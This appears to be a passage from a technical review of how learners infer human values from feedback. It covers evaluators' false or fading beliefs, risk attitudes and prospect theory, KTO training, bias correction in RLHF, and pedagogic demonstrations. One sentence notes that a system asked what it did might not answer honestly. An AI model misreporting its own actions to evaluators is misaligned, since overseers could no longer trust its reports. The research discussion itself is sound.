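Here $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$ contains every return function that is a sum of rewards for individual states, and $\ker \mathbf{B}$ contains every return function that the evaluator would expect to be zero whatever they observed. If zero is the only function in both sets, the feedback determines the true return function up to a constant, and small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return function.

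However, nobody looks at a log and assigns a probability to every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré assume instead that people think in terms of features, such as "the program works" or "the system deleted my files". If $R_\omega$ is how much the person values feature $\omega$, then

$$G(s) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(s)\, R_\omega, \qquad \hat G(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\, R_\omega$$

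where $\lambda_\omega(s)$ is how strongly the feature is really present and $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ is how strongly the person believes it to be present. A learner that knows λ and ε can use the feedback to solve for the values.

A learner can infer an evaluator's values even if the evaluator's beliefs are false, as long as those beliefs are varied enough. Suppose someone assigns a value of 5 when they think the program works and no files are missing, and −3 when they think the program works but the system deleted their files. The learner can infer that deleting the files lowers the value by 8. If it never occurs to the person that the system might delete files, the learner can't tell from their feedback how much they would mind. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs about the various observations can be scaled and added to produce every combination of features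 that can really occur. Features that always go together, both in reality and in the person's mind, don't need separate values.

A designer won't have an exact list of a person's features either. Lang and Forré show that a different list works if a linear formula can translate it into the person's features in a way that fits the person's beliefs. They suggest adapting a large AI model to supply such a list, but haven't tested this. A longer list is more likely to include what the person cares about, but the learner then has to work out more values from the same feedback.

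Lang and colleagues also suggest ways to make the evaluator's beliefs more accurate. Developers could pay for full inspections of some of the work and combine them with cheaper partial ones. Evaluators could also ask the system what it did, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee an honest answer.

### Beliefs that fade

People also forget things. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models someone who acts sensibly on a faulty memory. At each step the person may lose some of what they remember, and then works out their beliefs again from what is left.

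In one simulation, a person has to look at an object in a room, walk down a corridor, and choose the end that has a matching object. At each step, the person forgets each sighting of the object with probability θ. Someone with θ = 0 takes one look and goes straight to the correct end. At θ = 0.4, they linger to get several looks. Lingering helps because a single sighting has a 22% chance of surviving three steps, while at least one of three sightings has a 52% chance. At θ = 0.7, they sometimes turn back to check again. At θ = 1, they guess without looking. A learner that assumed perfect memory might infer that the person who turns back likes the room or is acting at random.

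To estimate θ, the learner tries values from 0 to 1 and simulates many possible memories for each. After every move, it gives more weight to the simulations that predicted the move. The learner's average error fell by 90% within 45 steps. An assistant that used these estimates learned to leave people with good memories alone and to remind moderately forgetful people of what they had seen. It told the most forgetful people where to go, because they would have forgotten a reminder immediately.

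This was all simulated, and the learner already knew the person's goal, how the maze worked and what form the forgetting took. Researchers still have to show that a learner could infer memory and preferences together. The simulated people had also learned to allow for their own forgetfulness. Someone who overestimates their memory wouldn't turn back to check, so the learner could mistake them for someone who doesn't care where they end up.

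### People who are still learning

People can also be wrong about what they will enjoy. Someone new to films may try several genres before discovering that they like thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers what a recommender can infer from such a person's choices if it never sees how much they enjoyed each film.

As mentioned earlier, a learner that assumes only that the person's average shortfall shrinks towards zero can find their favourite but can't rank the rest. In symbols, this "no-regret" assumption is

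$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(r(a^*) - r(a_t)\big) \to 0$$

Here $a^*$ is the best choice and $a_t$ is the choice at time $t$. The recommender can always guess that the person's latest choice is the best one. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the recommender's total shortfall is then at most 1 more than the person's.

The recommender can't rank the other genres for someone who watches only thrillers. This person has no regret if thrillers are worth 1 to them and other genres are worth 0, or if they like every genre equally. The recommender can't tell these cases apart however long it observes them, so its estimate stays wrong in at least one. The person's early experiments may not reveal the ranking either, because the assumption doesn't restrict how people experiment. They could try the genres they like least as often as their second favourite.

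A Boltzmann-rational person who is still learning chooses according to their current estimate of each reward, and the estimates gradually become accurate. The recommender can then count choices. If $p(a)$ is the share of choices that went to option $a$, and there are $n$ options, it estimates

$$r(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log p(a) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a'} \log p(a')\Big)$$

which sets the average reward to zero. Suppose someone who knows their own tastes would choose thrillers 70% of the time, comedies 20% and westerns 10%. With β = 1, thrillers are worth 1.95 more to them than westerns. If they choose evenly between the genres for the first 100 films and at these rates for the next 900, the recommender will estimate a gap of about 1.68. After 10,000 films, the estimate will be about 1.92, because the early choices make up a smaller share of the total.

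This works only because the person never stops making mistakes. With a fixed β, they keep choosing westerns 10% of the time even after they know they prefer thrillers, so they never satisfy the no-regret assumption. If they became more consistent as they learned, they would eventually stop choosing westerns, and their later choices would reveal little about how much they disliked westerns. The guarantee is also weak for options people rarely choose, which may include the ones they would most want an assistant to avoid.

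## How are risk attitudes and known biases built in?

People can have accurate beliefs and still not know how a choice will turn out. Their choice then depends on their attitude to risk as well as how much they value each outcome.

### Risk aversion as a curved utility

In expected utility theory, the standard account of risky choice in economics, a utility function $u$ gives the value of each outcome, and a person picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. People are risk averse if their utility function gets flatter as amounts grow. Suppose $u(x) = \sqrt{x}$. An even chance of 100 or nothing has an expected utility of 5, the same as a sure 25. This person would therefore take a sure 30 over the gamble, even though the gamble pays 50 on average.

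A Boltzmann learner can already represent risk aversion if it infers a separate reward for each outcome. It goes wrong if it assumes that \$100 is worth exactly twice as much as \$50.

But a utility curve that explains caution about small bets can imply absurd caution about large ones. Suppose someone has the utility function $1 - e^{-ax}$ and turns down an even chance of losing 100 or winning 110. Then $a$ must be at least 0.00091, and they would also turn down an even chance of losing 800 or winning any amount. The economist Matthew Rabin proved a more general version in 2000. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) give this problem as one reason to look beyond expected utility.

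### Prospect theory

The best-known alternative is cumulative prospect theory, which comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which is often what they already have. The value of a gain or loss $x$ is

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{0.88} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

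The exponent makes each extra dollar matter slightly less than the one before. The factor of 2.25 makes a loss count for more than a gain of the same size, an effect called loss aversion. Both numbers are medians, and people vary around them.

People also treat a probability $p$ as if it were a weight

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For gains, a 5% chance gets a weight of 0.13 and a 95% chance gets a weight of 0.79. The table shows the sure amount that would be just as good or bad as each gamble.

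| Gamble | Average outcome | Equivalent sure amount |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning 100 | +5 | +10 |
| 95% chance of winning 100 | +95 | +77 |
| 5% chance of losing 100 | −5 | −8 |
| 95% chance of losing 100 | −95 | −83 |

The same person therefore takes the 5% chance of winning 100 over a sure 5, but takes a sure 95 over a 95% chance of winning 100. They also pay to avoid a small chance of a loss, but risk a nearly certain loss rather than accept a smaller sure one. *Advances in Prospect Theory* calls this a fourfold pattern and reports an experiment that confirms it.

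Suppose an expected-utility learner is given only the first choice. If it assumes that utility has the form $x^a$, it has to infer that $a$ is above 1, which means the person likes risk. It then wrongly predicts that they will also gamble on the 95% chance.

A more flexible curve, which bends upwards for small amounts and downwards for large ones, could explain both choices. But no curve can explain a preference that reverses when both probabilities in the second choice are divided by ten, because in expected utility theory this can't change which option is better. Prospect theory predicts such a reversal, in which someone who prefers a sure 95 to a 95% chance of 100 will prefer a 9.5% chance of 100 to a 10% chance of 95.

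The word "cumulative" refers to how prizes are weighted in a gamble that has several. The weight of a prize is $w$ applied to the chance of doing at least that well, minus $w$ applied to the chance of doing better. With a 5% chance of winning 100 and another 5% chance of winning 90, the top prize has a weight of 0.13 and the second only 0.05.

Ignoring these distortions can change the inferred values. Suppose losing a bicycle would be as bad for its owner as losing 100, and there is a 5% chance that a thief will take it. The owner will pay up to 8.26 for a lock that removes the risk. A learner that assumes the owner weighs probabilities correctly would conclude that the bicycle is worth 165 to them.

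A learner can incorporate prospect theory into the Boltzmann formula by replacing expected reward with prospect theory's weighted value. It must then estimate several more parameters for each person. Models fitted to much larger datasets now predict risky choices better than prospect theory does.

### Inferring attitudes to risk from driving

Singh and colleagues take a different approach, extending a method that Majumdar, Singh and colleagues published earlier in 2017. They assume that people judge an uncertain cost by a coherent risk measure, such as the average cost in the worst 20% of cases. If tailgating has a 10% chance of a crash that costs 10, its average cost is 1 overall but 5 in the worst 20% of cases.

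A risk measure is coherent if it satisfies four axioms. An option that costs less in every case can't be riskier. Adding a fixed cost raises the risk by that amount, and doubling every cost doubles the risk. Finally, the risk of two costs together can't exceed the sum of their separate risks, so spreading one's bets never hurts. Any measure that satisfies these axioms has the form

$$\rho(Z) = \max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \sum_i q_i Z_i$$

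Here $Z_i$ is the cost in case $i$, and $\mathcal{Q}$ is a set of probability distributions. In effect, the person considers several possible sets of odds and plans for the worst. In the tailgating example, the worst distribution in the set raises the chance of a crash from 10% to 50%.

This also explains why people avoid unknown odds. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix. People prefer to draw from the first urn when red wins a prize, and they still prefer it when black wins. No single belief about the second urn can explain both choices. But if someone considers any share of red balls from 40% to 60% possible, the worst case for either colour is a 40% chance of winning, so the first urn is better both times.

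The learner must infer $\mathcal{Q}$. For one-off decisions with known costs, it starts with every possible distribution and uses each observed choice to rule some out. Singh and colleagues prove that its predictions eventually match the person's behaviour. For longer tasks, they use the Boltzmann formula with $\rho$ in place of the average cost and fit $\mathcal{Q}$ and the costs together.

They tested this on ten people in a driving simulator. Participants had to follow a car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the car in front had a 30% chance each of braking, accelerating or carrying on, and a 10% chance of changing lanes. Participants knew the possible manoeuvres but not their probabilities. The learner trained on one minute of driving and predicted the next.

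For all ten people, the risk-sensitive learner predicted the distance between the cars with 3% to 22% less error than a learner that assumed people minimise average cost. The gain was largest for a cautious driver who stayed about six car lengths behind, and smallest for one who stayed about three car lengths behind and seemed to care only about average cost.

The two learners also inferred different preferences for some people. For one participant, the risk-neutral learner put 2.5 times as much weight on not getting too close to the car in front as the risk-sensitive learner did. The risk-sensitive learner attributed more of the person's caution to how they viewed the odds, and put nearly three times as much weight on keeping up as the risk-neutral learner did. Nobody knows which was right, although the risk-sensitive learner predicted this person's distance about 13% better.

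This method can't separate risk aversion from a false belief. Someone who is neutral about risk but thinks the car brakes 60% of the time also fits the formula, with a set $\mathcal{Q}$ that contains only that belief. The cautious driver acted as if the chance of braking was between 50% and 85%. Because that range doesn't include the true 30%, they may simply have misjudged the other car after a minute or two of practice.

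### Predicting cautious partners

A robot may need to predict how people will act under risk even when it knows what they want. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) compared the Boltzmann model with a version that uses cumulative prospect theory.

In an online survey, 30 people imagined driving a rental car towards a yellow light. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would get a \$500 ticket. If they stopped, they would pay a fine for returning the car late. Most people chose to stop, even when the chance of a red light was only 5% and accelerating was better on average. The Boltzmann model can't predict this, because it never gives the worse of two options a probability above 50%. The prospect theory model fitted these choices much better. When the chance of a red light was 95%, stopping was the better option and the two models did equally well.

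Another study asked 50 people which of two cup towers they would build with a robot. A stable tower was worth 20 points, and an unstable one was worth 105 but collapsed 80% of the time. The unstable tower was therefore worth 21 points on average, but most people chose the stable one. The prospect theory model again fitted much better.

With Tversky and Kahneman's own parameter estimates, their theory gives the wrong answer here, because the unstable tower has a value of 15.7 and the stable one 14.0. The model succeeded because Kwon and colleagues fitted new parameters to the choices it had to explain. With six adjustable numbers, it was almost certain to match the share of people who chose each tower. The reported significance (p < 0.001) also seems to come from comparing 30 samples of the fitted parameters, not people.

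The better evidence is from ten people who built towers with a real robot arm. They built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The Boltzmann model predicted the unstable tower, so the robot often reached for a cup that the person wanted. With the prospect theory model, people finished faster (p < 0.05) and the arm travelled a shorter distance, though the difference in distance is just short of significance in a two-sided test. The robot had the points and probabilities in advance, so none of these studies tested whether prospect theory helps a learner infer values.

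### Prospect theory as a training objective

Prospect theory has also influenced how companies and researchers train language models. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), from Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, learns from answers that people have marked as good or bad, with no need for comparisons. Let $r$ be the logarithm of how much more likely the trained model is to give an answer than the original model was. Let $z_0$ be the reference point, which is roughly the average of $r$ over the model's own answers. Training maximises

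$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(b(r - z_0)\big) & \text{for a good answer} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(b(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{for a bad answer} \end{cases}$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is an S-shaped curve and $b$ sets how quickly it levels off. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ determine how much gains and losses count.

With the usual $b = 0.1$, the value of a good answer is 0.5 at the reference point, 0.88 when $r$ is 20 above it, and 0.998 when $r$ is 60 above it. The curve is almost flat there, so the answer has little further effect on training. A good answer also has little effect if the model gives it an extremely low probability. This helps if someone marked a bad answer as good by mistake, but hurts if the answer is correct and hard to learn.

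KTO matched or beat direct preference optimization (DPO) on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, even though it used weaker feedback. In one test, it still beat DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good answers. *MR-Align* (2025), which builds on KTO to make reasoning models more accurate, cites KTO's robustness to uneven numbers of good and bad labels.

Ethayarajh and colleagues varied the value function and measured accuracy on school maths problems (GSM8K) and a set of hard reasoning tasks (BBH).

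| Training method | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO, gains and losses count equally | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, losses count twice as much | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO, gains count twice as much | 43.0 | 45.3 |
| KTO, no reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO, straight line instead of S-curve | 42.0 | 6.1 |

The reference point and the S-curve both helped, but making losses count twice as much as gains, close to the human estimate of 2.25, made the results worse. By default, KTO has no loss aversion. It also leaves out probability weighting, because people don't see how likely a model is to give each answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that people almost certainly don't judge text the way they judge monetary gambles.

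KTO puts prospect theory's value function in its objective, so on a literal reading it optimises for the bias rather than correcting it. To correct the bias, a learner would instead put prospect theory in its human model, infer what the person values without the distortion, and then pursue that.

Suppose a bold answer has a 70% chance of being 3 points better than a user expects and a 30% chance of being 2 points worse, while a cautious answer is always 1 point better. The bold answer has the higher average, at 1.5 points. But if losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, the bold answer's value falls to 0.75, so a system that maximised loss-averse value would give the cautious answer.

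In practice, KTO with its default settings models neither loss aversion nor probability weighting, which leaves little human bias to optimise for. It seems more useful to think of KTO as a training method that works well even with bad labels. The maths and reasoning tests can't show whether it captures anyone's values.

Switching from comparisons to a prospect theory model also creates an ambiguity. Someone might compare two answers that are 3 and 1 points better than they expected, or two that are 1 and 3 points worse. The gap is 2 points in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts the same choices. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that comparisons therefore can't determine how much value people get from the answers relative to a fixed reference point.

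### Order, framing and anchoring

Some biases in comparison data are easy to correct. Suppose a labeller values answer A 1 unit more than answer B, but also adds 1 unit to whichever answer comes first. With β = 1, they pick A 88% of the time when it is first and 50% of the time when it is second. Showing each order equally often stops the position bias from favouring either answer overall, but a learner that pools the results estimates the gap as 0.8 instead of 1. If the learner adds a term for position to its model of the labeller, it recovers the true gap.

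Framing is harder to correct, because a description can move the reference point. Suppose someone can have 50 for sure or toss a coin for 100. With the 1992 estimates, the sure 50 has a value of 31 and the coin toss 24, so they take the 50. Now suppose they get 100 first, and must either give back 50 or toss a coin to give back all or nothing. The values are now −70 and −59, so they toss the coin, although the possible final amounts are the same. Framing could affect a labeller's judgement in the same way when one summary says a treatment saves half of patients and another says half of them die.

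Anchoring occurs when an early piece of information influences later judgments too much. For example, a doctor who sees "asthma" on a patient's chart may overlook signs of heart failure. Swapping the order of two answers doesn't reduce this bias if the anchor is in the question.

### Lowering β for suspect comparisons

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes a general method for biases like these. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability $D$ that a bias influenced the labeller's choice. The learner then sets

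$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

In the larger of two experiments, $k$ was 30 and θ was 0.4. With these values, a choice with a 20% chance of bias gets a β of 0.998 and one with a 60% chance gets 0.002, so the method comes close to simply keeping some labels and throwing out the rest.

The judge assesses the labeller's choice as well as the question. One question describes Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. People tend to say that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. An answer that avoids this mistake keeps a high β. When the researchers scored only the question, the benefit disappeared.

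The larger experiment used about 29,000 multiple-choice items covering 29 biases. Each item had a correct answer and a biased one. The researchers simulated the labellers, and in the main test three quarters of the labels favoured the biased answer. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model.

| Correct to biased labels | Correct answers with β = 1 | Correct answers with varying β |
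|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the language model answered 42.4% of the questions correctly. The method didn't significantly change the model's score on TruthfulQA, a general test of truthfulness. In a smaller experiment with 205 questions, varying β also beat fixed values, but its advantage over the untrained model wasn't significant with only 21 test questions.

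The comparison with fixed values of β is less impressive than it looks, because a fixed β only rescales the rewards, and no rescaling could have corrected for a dataset in which most labels were wrong.

It is also unclear how much the system learned from the labellers. If the judge removes most of the biased choices, the labels that remain are largely those that match its own judgements. A comparison with training directly on the judge's judgements would show whether the labels added anything, but the paper doesn't include one. The method barely helped with the four biases that the judge detected less than 55% of the time.

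In the larger experiment, the researchers also used 20 examples with known answers for each bias to find the biases on which the judge was usually wrong, and reversed its scores for those. This correction required correct answers and labels for the type of bias, which real feedback doesn't include.

Lowering β also discards information that a learner could use if the direction and size of the bias were known, as with answer order or the students' thesis forecasts. Lowering β makes more sense when a bias is suspected but its size is unknown.

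### Is risk aversion a mistake?

The Linda question has a right answer whatever people value, so correcting it doesn't overrule anyone's preferences. Risk aversion, where people give up a little on average to avoid a bad outcome, is harder to classify. Kwon and colleagues call it a cognitive bias that leads to suboptimal choices, while Singh and colleagues model the same behavior with axioms meant to ensure that risk assessments are rational.

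The people who built the stable tower gave up one point on average for a guaranteed 20. That is a mistake only if their goal was to maximise their average score. For someone building one tower, taking the 20 points seems reasonable. Even over ten towers, the unstable design has a 38% chance of scoring less than the stable one. Expected utility theory also allows people to be cautious with money, because losing one's last \$100 is worse than losing \$100 out of a million.

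The case for correction is stronger when people misjudge the odds. Suppose someone faces 20 separate 5% risks of losing 100 and pays 8.26 to remove each one. They pay 165 in total to avoid an average loss of 100, and would lose less without protection about 74% of the time. If they change their mind after seeing these figures, they probably never wanted to pay that much. If they still want to pay, perhaps because they value not having to worry, an assistant should respect that.

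Framing effects are also errors, since the person makes opposite choices about the same amounts of money. But we can't tell from the inconsistency which choice they would stand by. Loss aversion may or may not be an error. If losing something really feels more than twice as bad as gaining it feels good, people have a reason to avoid losses, but if they only expect it to feel that bad, their forecast is wrong.

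A robot that only has to avoid reaching for the same cup as a person just needs to predict what the person will do, so it doesn't need to know whether their behavior reflects a bias or a preference. The distinction matters more for a car that drives on someone's behalf. If a cautious driver stayed six car lengths back because they overestimated how often the car ahead would brake, their own car could safely follow more closely once they knew the real odds. If they knew the odds and still wanted the space, a car that followed more closely would be ignoring what they want.

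## What changes when people choose in order to teach?

People sometimes do a task differently when they know someone is learning from them. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of cooking a chicken. A cook working alone washes their hands after touching the raw meat, while a cook teaching a beginner also makes sure the beginner sees them do it.

A literal human acts only to do the task well, while a pedagogic human acts so that an observer can infer the goal. A literal learner assumes that people are literal, as standard IRL does. A pragmatic learner expects people to teach, so it also considers the clearer demonstrations they could have given but didn't.

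### Reasoning about a teacher

Write $d$ for a demonstration and $r$ for a reward function, and suppose every reward function is equally likely beforehand. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{literal human:} \quad & H_0(d \mid r) \propto e^{\beta r(d)} \\
\text{literal learner:} \quad & R_0(r \mid d) \propto H_0(d \mid r) \\
\text{pedagogic human:} \quad & H_1(d \mid r) \propto R_0(r \mid d)^{\alpha} \\
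\text{pragmatic learner:} \quad & R_1(r \mid d) \propto H_1(d \mid r)
\end{aligned}$$

At α = 0 the pedagogic human picks demonstrations at random, and as α grows, they become more likely to pick the most informative one. The sequence could continue with a person who teaches the pragmatic learner, and so on.

Suppose a robot watches someone cross a yard to find out whether it may drive on the grass. The pavement is always the better route. Walking on the grass is worth 1 less if the grass is fine to walk on, and 5 less if it is off limits. With α = β = 1, people walk on the grass this often:

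| | Grass is fine | Grass is off limits |
|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 27% | 0.7% |
| Pedagogic human | 70% | 4% |

When the grass is fine, the pedagogic human usually takes the worse route because it is the better lesson.

If the person takes the pavement, the literal learner puts the probability that the grass is off limits at 58%, and the pragmatic learner puts it at 76%. The pragmatic learner reasons that a teacher would probably have walked on the grass if that were allowed. The 76% estimate is too high if the person was just taking the best route.

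### What people do when asked to show

Ho and colleagues tested whether people teach like this. In their first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The other, the teaching group, earned a bonus based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. For two of the goals, some routes made the destination clearer than others. People in the teaching group took the clearer route 1.8 times out of 3 on average, compared with 1.05 in the other group (p < 0.001).

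The second experiment used tiles of three colours, each of which could be safe or carry a 2-point penalty. The 58 participants knew which colours were safe. Half of them just collected points. The other half did the same, but the researchers told them that another person would learn from watching their route, use that knowledge on a different grid, and add to their bonus.

The first group took efficient routes. The teaching group visited a greater variety of safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used plain ones, and revisited tiles more often, an average of 1.38 times compared with 0.10 in the first group. A standard IRL learner, which does not account for teaching, inferred the rewards more accurately from the teaching group's routes.

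Participants could teach without lowering their scores, because extra steps on safe tiles lost no points, and both groups earned about the same number of points. People might teach less when it takes more time or effort. The participants also believed they were teaching a person, and they may have different ideas about what a robot will understand.

### Why teaching can be optimal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The game does not reward teaching directly. The human teaches when a better-informed robot will bring her more reward than she gives up by teaching.

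In the paper's example, the human makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, she likes staples very slightly more.

If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A literal learner concludes that θ is somewhere between 0 and 0.5, or 0.25 on average, and makes 90 staples. The total is 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less, but the robot concludes that she values them equally and makes 50 of each. The total is then 51, about 4 higher.

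In this game she should make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554, whereas someone who ignores the robot would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to depart from expert behaviour. But they prove only that teaching is better in some games, and the best pair of strategies relies on the human and the robot being able to coordinate perfectly in advance.

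Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replace the perfect human with a Boltzmann-rational one:

$$P(a_H \mid s, b, a_R; \theta) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,\, b,\, a_H,\, a_R;\, \theta)}$$

Here $a_H$ and $a_R$ are the human's and the robot's actions, and $b$ is the robot's current belief about θ. Because $Q$ depends on $b$, the human values actions that correct the robot's mistakes. The robot uses the same formula to interpret her actions. Her best action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on how she chooses, so the method looks for a way of choosing and a way of interpreting that are consistent with each other.

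In a simulated kitchen, the human wants soup but the robot expects salad. She waits instead of adding spinach. A pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, and helps with the soup. A literal robot does not work out what she wants from the same actions.

With four recipes and β = 5, a teaching human and a pragmatic robot cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a literal human and a standard IRL robot. At β = 1, the rates were 29% and 24%, because the human's choices were too noisy to convey much information. The simulated humans followed exactly the model the robot assumed. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made such games much faster to solve and found that teaching also emerged in larger ones.

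Fisac and colleagues point out that several conventions can be consistent. A human could press a blue button to ask for a blue object, or for a red one, as long as the robot interprets the press the same way. If the robot uses a different convention, it will misunderstand her.

### Which wrong assumption is worse?

A designer may not know whether people will teach. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare the four possible pairings. They prove that the payoff the human and the learner share never rises from one line of this list to the next:

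1. The human teaches and the learner is pragmatic.
2. The human teaches but the learner is literal.
3. Both are literal.
4. The human is literal but the learner is pragmatic.

The proof has three steps. First, the pragmatic learner is the best response to a pedagogic human, so replacing it with a literal learner can't help. Second, with a literal learner, the pedagogic human does at least as well as the literal human, because the pedagogic human chooses in order to help the learner learn. Third, the literal learner is the best response to a literal human, so replacing it with a pragmatic learner can't help. The proof holds even if the human teaches imperfectly, as long as trying to teach doesn't make things worse.

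A literal learner with a teacher therefore never does worse than a pragmatic learner with a literal human. Milli and Dragan take this to suggest that a literal learner is the safer choice.

However, the theorem compares pairs with different humans in them, and a designer can choose only the learner. The designer needs to know how much each wrong assumption hurts performance with a given human, which the theorem doesn't establish. Suppose the robot in the yard can later take a shortcut over the grass. The robot loses 1 if the grass is off limits, and gains either 2 or 1.5 if the grass is fine. After seeing the person take the pavement, the literal learner still risks the shortcut, but the pragmatic learner doesn't.

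| Human | Learner | Average payoff, gain of 2 | Average payoff, gain of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 0.27 | 0.20 |

Both columns follow the proven order. With a gain of 2, the learner loses 0.23 by wrongly assuming that people teach and 0.18 by wrongly assuming that they don't. With a gain of 1.5, the losses are 0.05 and 0.25, so overlooking the teaching is worse. The pragmatic learner is the better choice if more than 57% of people teach when the gain is 2, or more than 17% when it is 1.5.

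### Real teachers are only partly pedagogic

The stronger argument for a literal learner comes from data. Milli and Dragan gave both kinds of learner the routes from the coloured-tile experiment and had them guess which of the eight possible reward functions was the true one. In their version of the pedagogic model, people trade off points in the game against how much the literal learner finds out.

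As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic learner did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal learner did with people who were. But the pragmatic learner did slightly worse than the literal one even when people were teaching, which the theorem rules out if people follow the model. That difference wasn't statistically significant, so the data don't show that pragmatic inference hurts with real teachers, but the large advantage it had in simulation disappeared.

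One reason is that some of the people asked to teach didn't. The pedagogic model fitted only 70% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pragmatic learner's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed. The pragmatic learner would still have been ahead, so the mixture explains only part of the result.

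The rest must come from ways of teaching that the model doesn't describe. Ho and colleagues saw an example in their first experiment, where people swerved on the way to one of the goals, perhaps to emphasise that they were heading straight for it, which the model hadn't predicted. Either kind of learner, literal or pragmatic, can misread a swerve, but a pragmatic learner relies more on knowing why the person chose that route over the others. Ho, Cushman and colleagues note in their work on communicative demonstrations that pauses and exaggerations carry meaning only if both sides understand that the person is communicating.

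A model of the teachers that mixed literal and pedagogic actions predicted their routes much better than a purely literal or purely pedagogic one, but using it didn't make the pragmatic learner more accurate. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, favour having the robot infer each person's strategy, but it isn't clear from these data that this would help.

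Milli and Dragan give a small example of how a model can predict better and infer worse. Suppose three tea drinkers and six coffee drinkers enter a cafe with three counters. Two of the tea drinkers go left and one goes to the middle, while two of the coffee drinkers go to the middle and four go right. One model has these proportions exactly right. Another swaps the coffee drinkers' proportions, so that two thirds go to the middle. The first predicts the counters better, but when someone goes to the middle, it gives even odds on tea or coffee. The second gives a probability of 2/3 to coffee, which matches the three people who went there. It gives the nine true drinks a joint probability of 0.148, compared with 0.125 for the first. (The paper misprints the second model's figure, but its claim holds.)

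The example works only because the learner wrongly assumes that tea and coffee drinkers are equally common. If it used the correct figure, that two thirds of customers drink coffee, the accurate human model would also give better inferences. A more accurate human model can make inferences worse only when something else in the learner is wrong, which is usually the case.

All of this evidence comes from about 60 people on one kind of grid. Whether people are choosing in order to teach should also matter less for the comparisons used in RLHF, because with only two answers to choose from, the clearest way to show a preference for A is to pick A. For example, if someone who prefers answer A picks it 88% of the time and someone who prefers B picks A 12% of the time, the four equations with α = 1 give the same percentages for teachers.

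### Learners that practise reading goals

A learner can benefit from pragmatic inference without assuming that anyone is teaching. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) trained simulated robots to arrange three blocks in 35 ways. If a red block is already beside a green one, moving a blue block next to the green one is ambiguous, and moving the green block to the blue one is clearer.

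The pedagogic teacher earned extra reward during training when it could infer its own goal from its own movements. It gave ambiguous demonstrations in 9% of the test situations that allowed them, compared with 64% for an ordinary teacher. The "pragmatic" learner also practised inferring its own goal from its own movements. The table shows how often each learner identified the teacher's goal.

| Teacher | Learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 1,000 demonstrations per goal |
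|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Literal | 31% | 75% |
| Ordinary | Pragmatic | 61% | 76% |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 50% | 80% |
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 69% | 85% |

The pragmatic learner did better than the literal one even with an ordinary teacher. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the pragmatic learner has no model of the teacher that could be wrong. It only gets better at telling goals apart. The biggest gains came when demonstrations were scarce. No humans took part, and the teacher gave the learner feedback on whether each guess was right.

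### Feedback that changes with the learner

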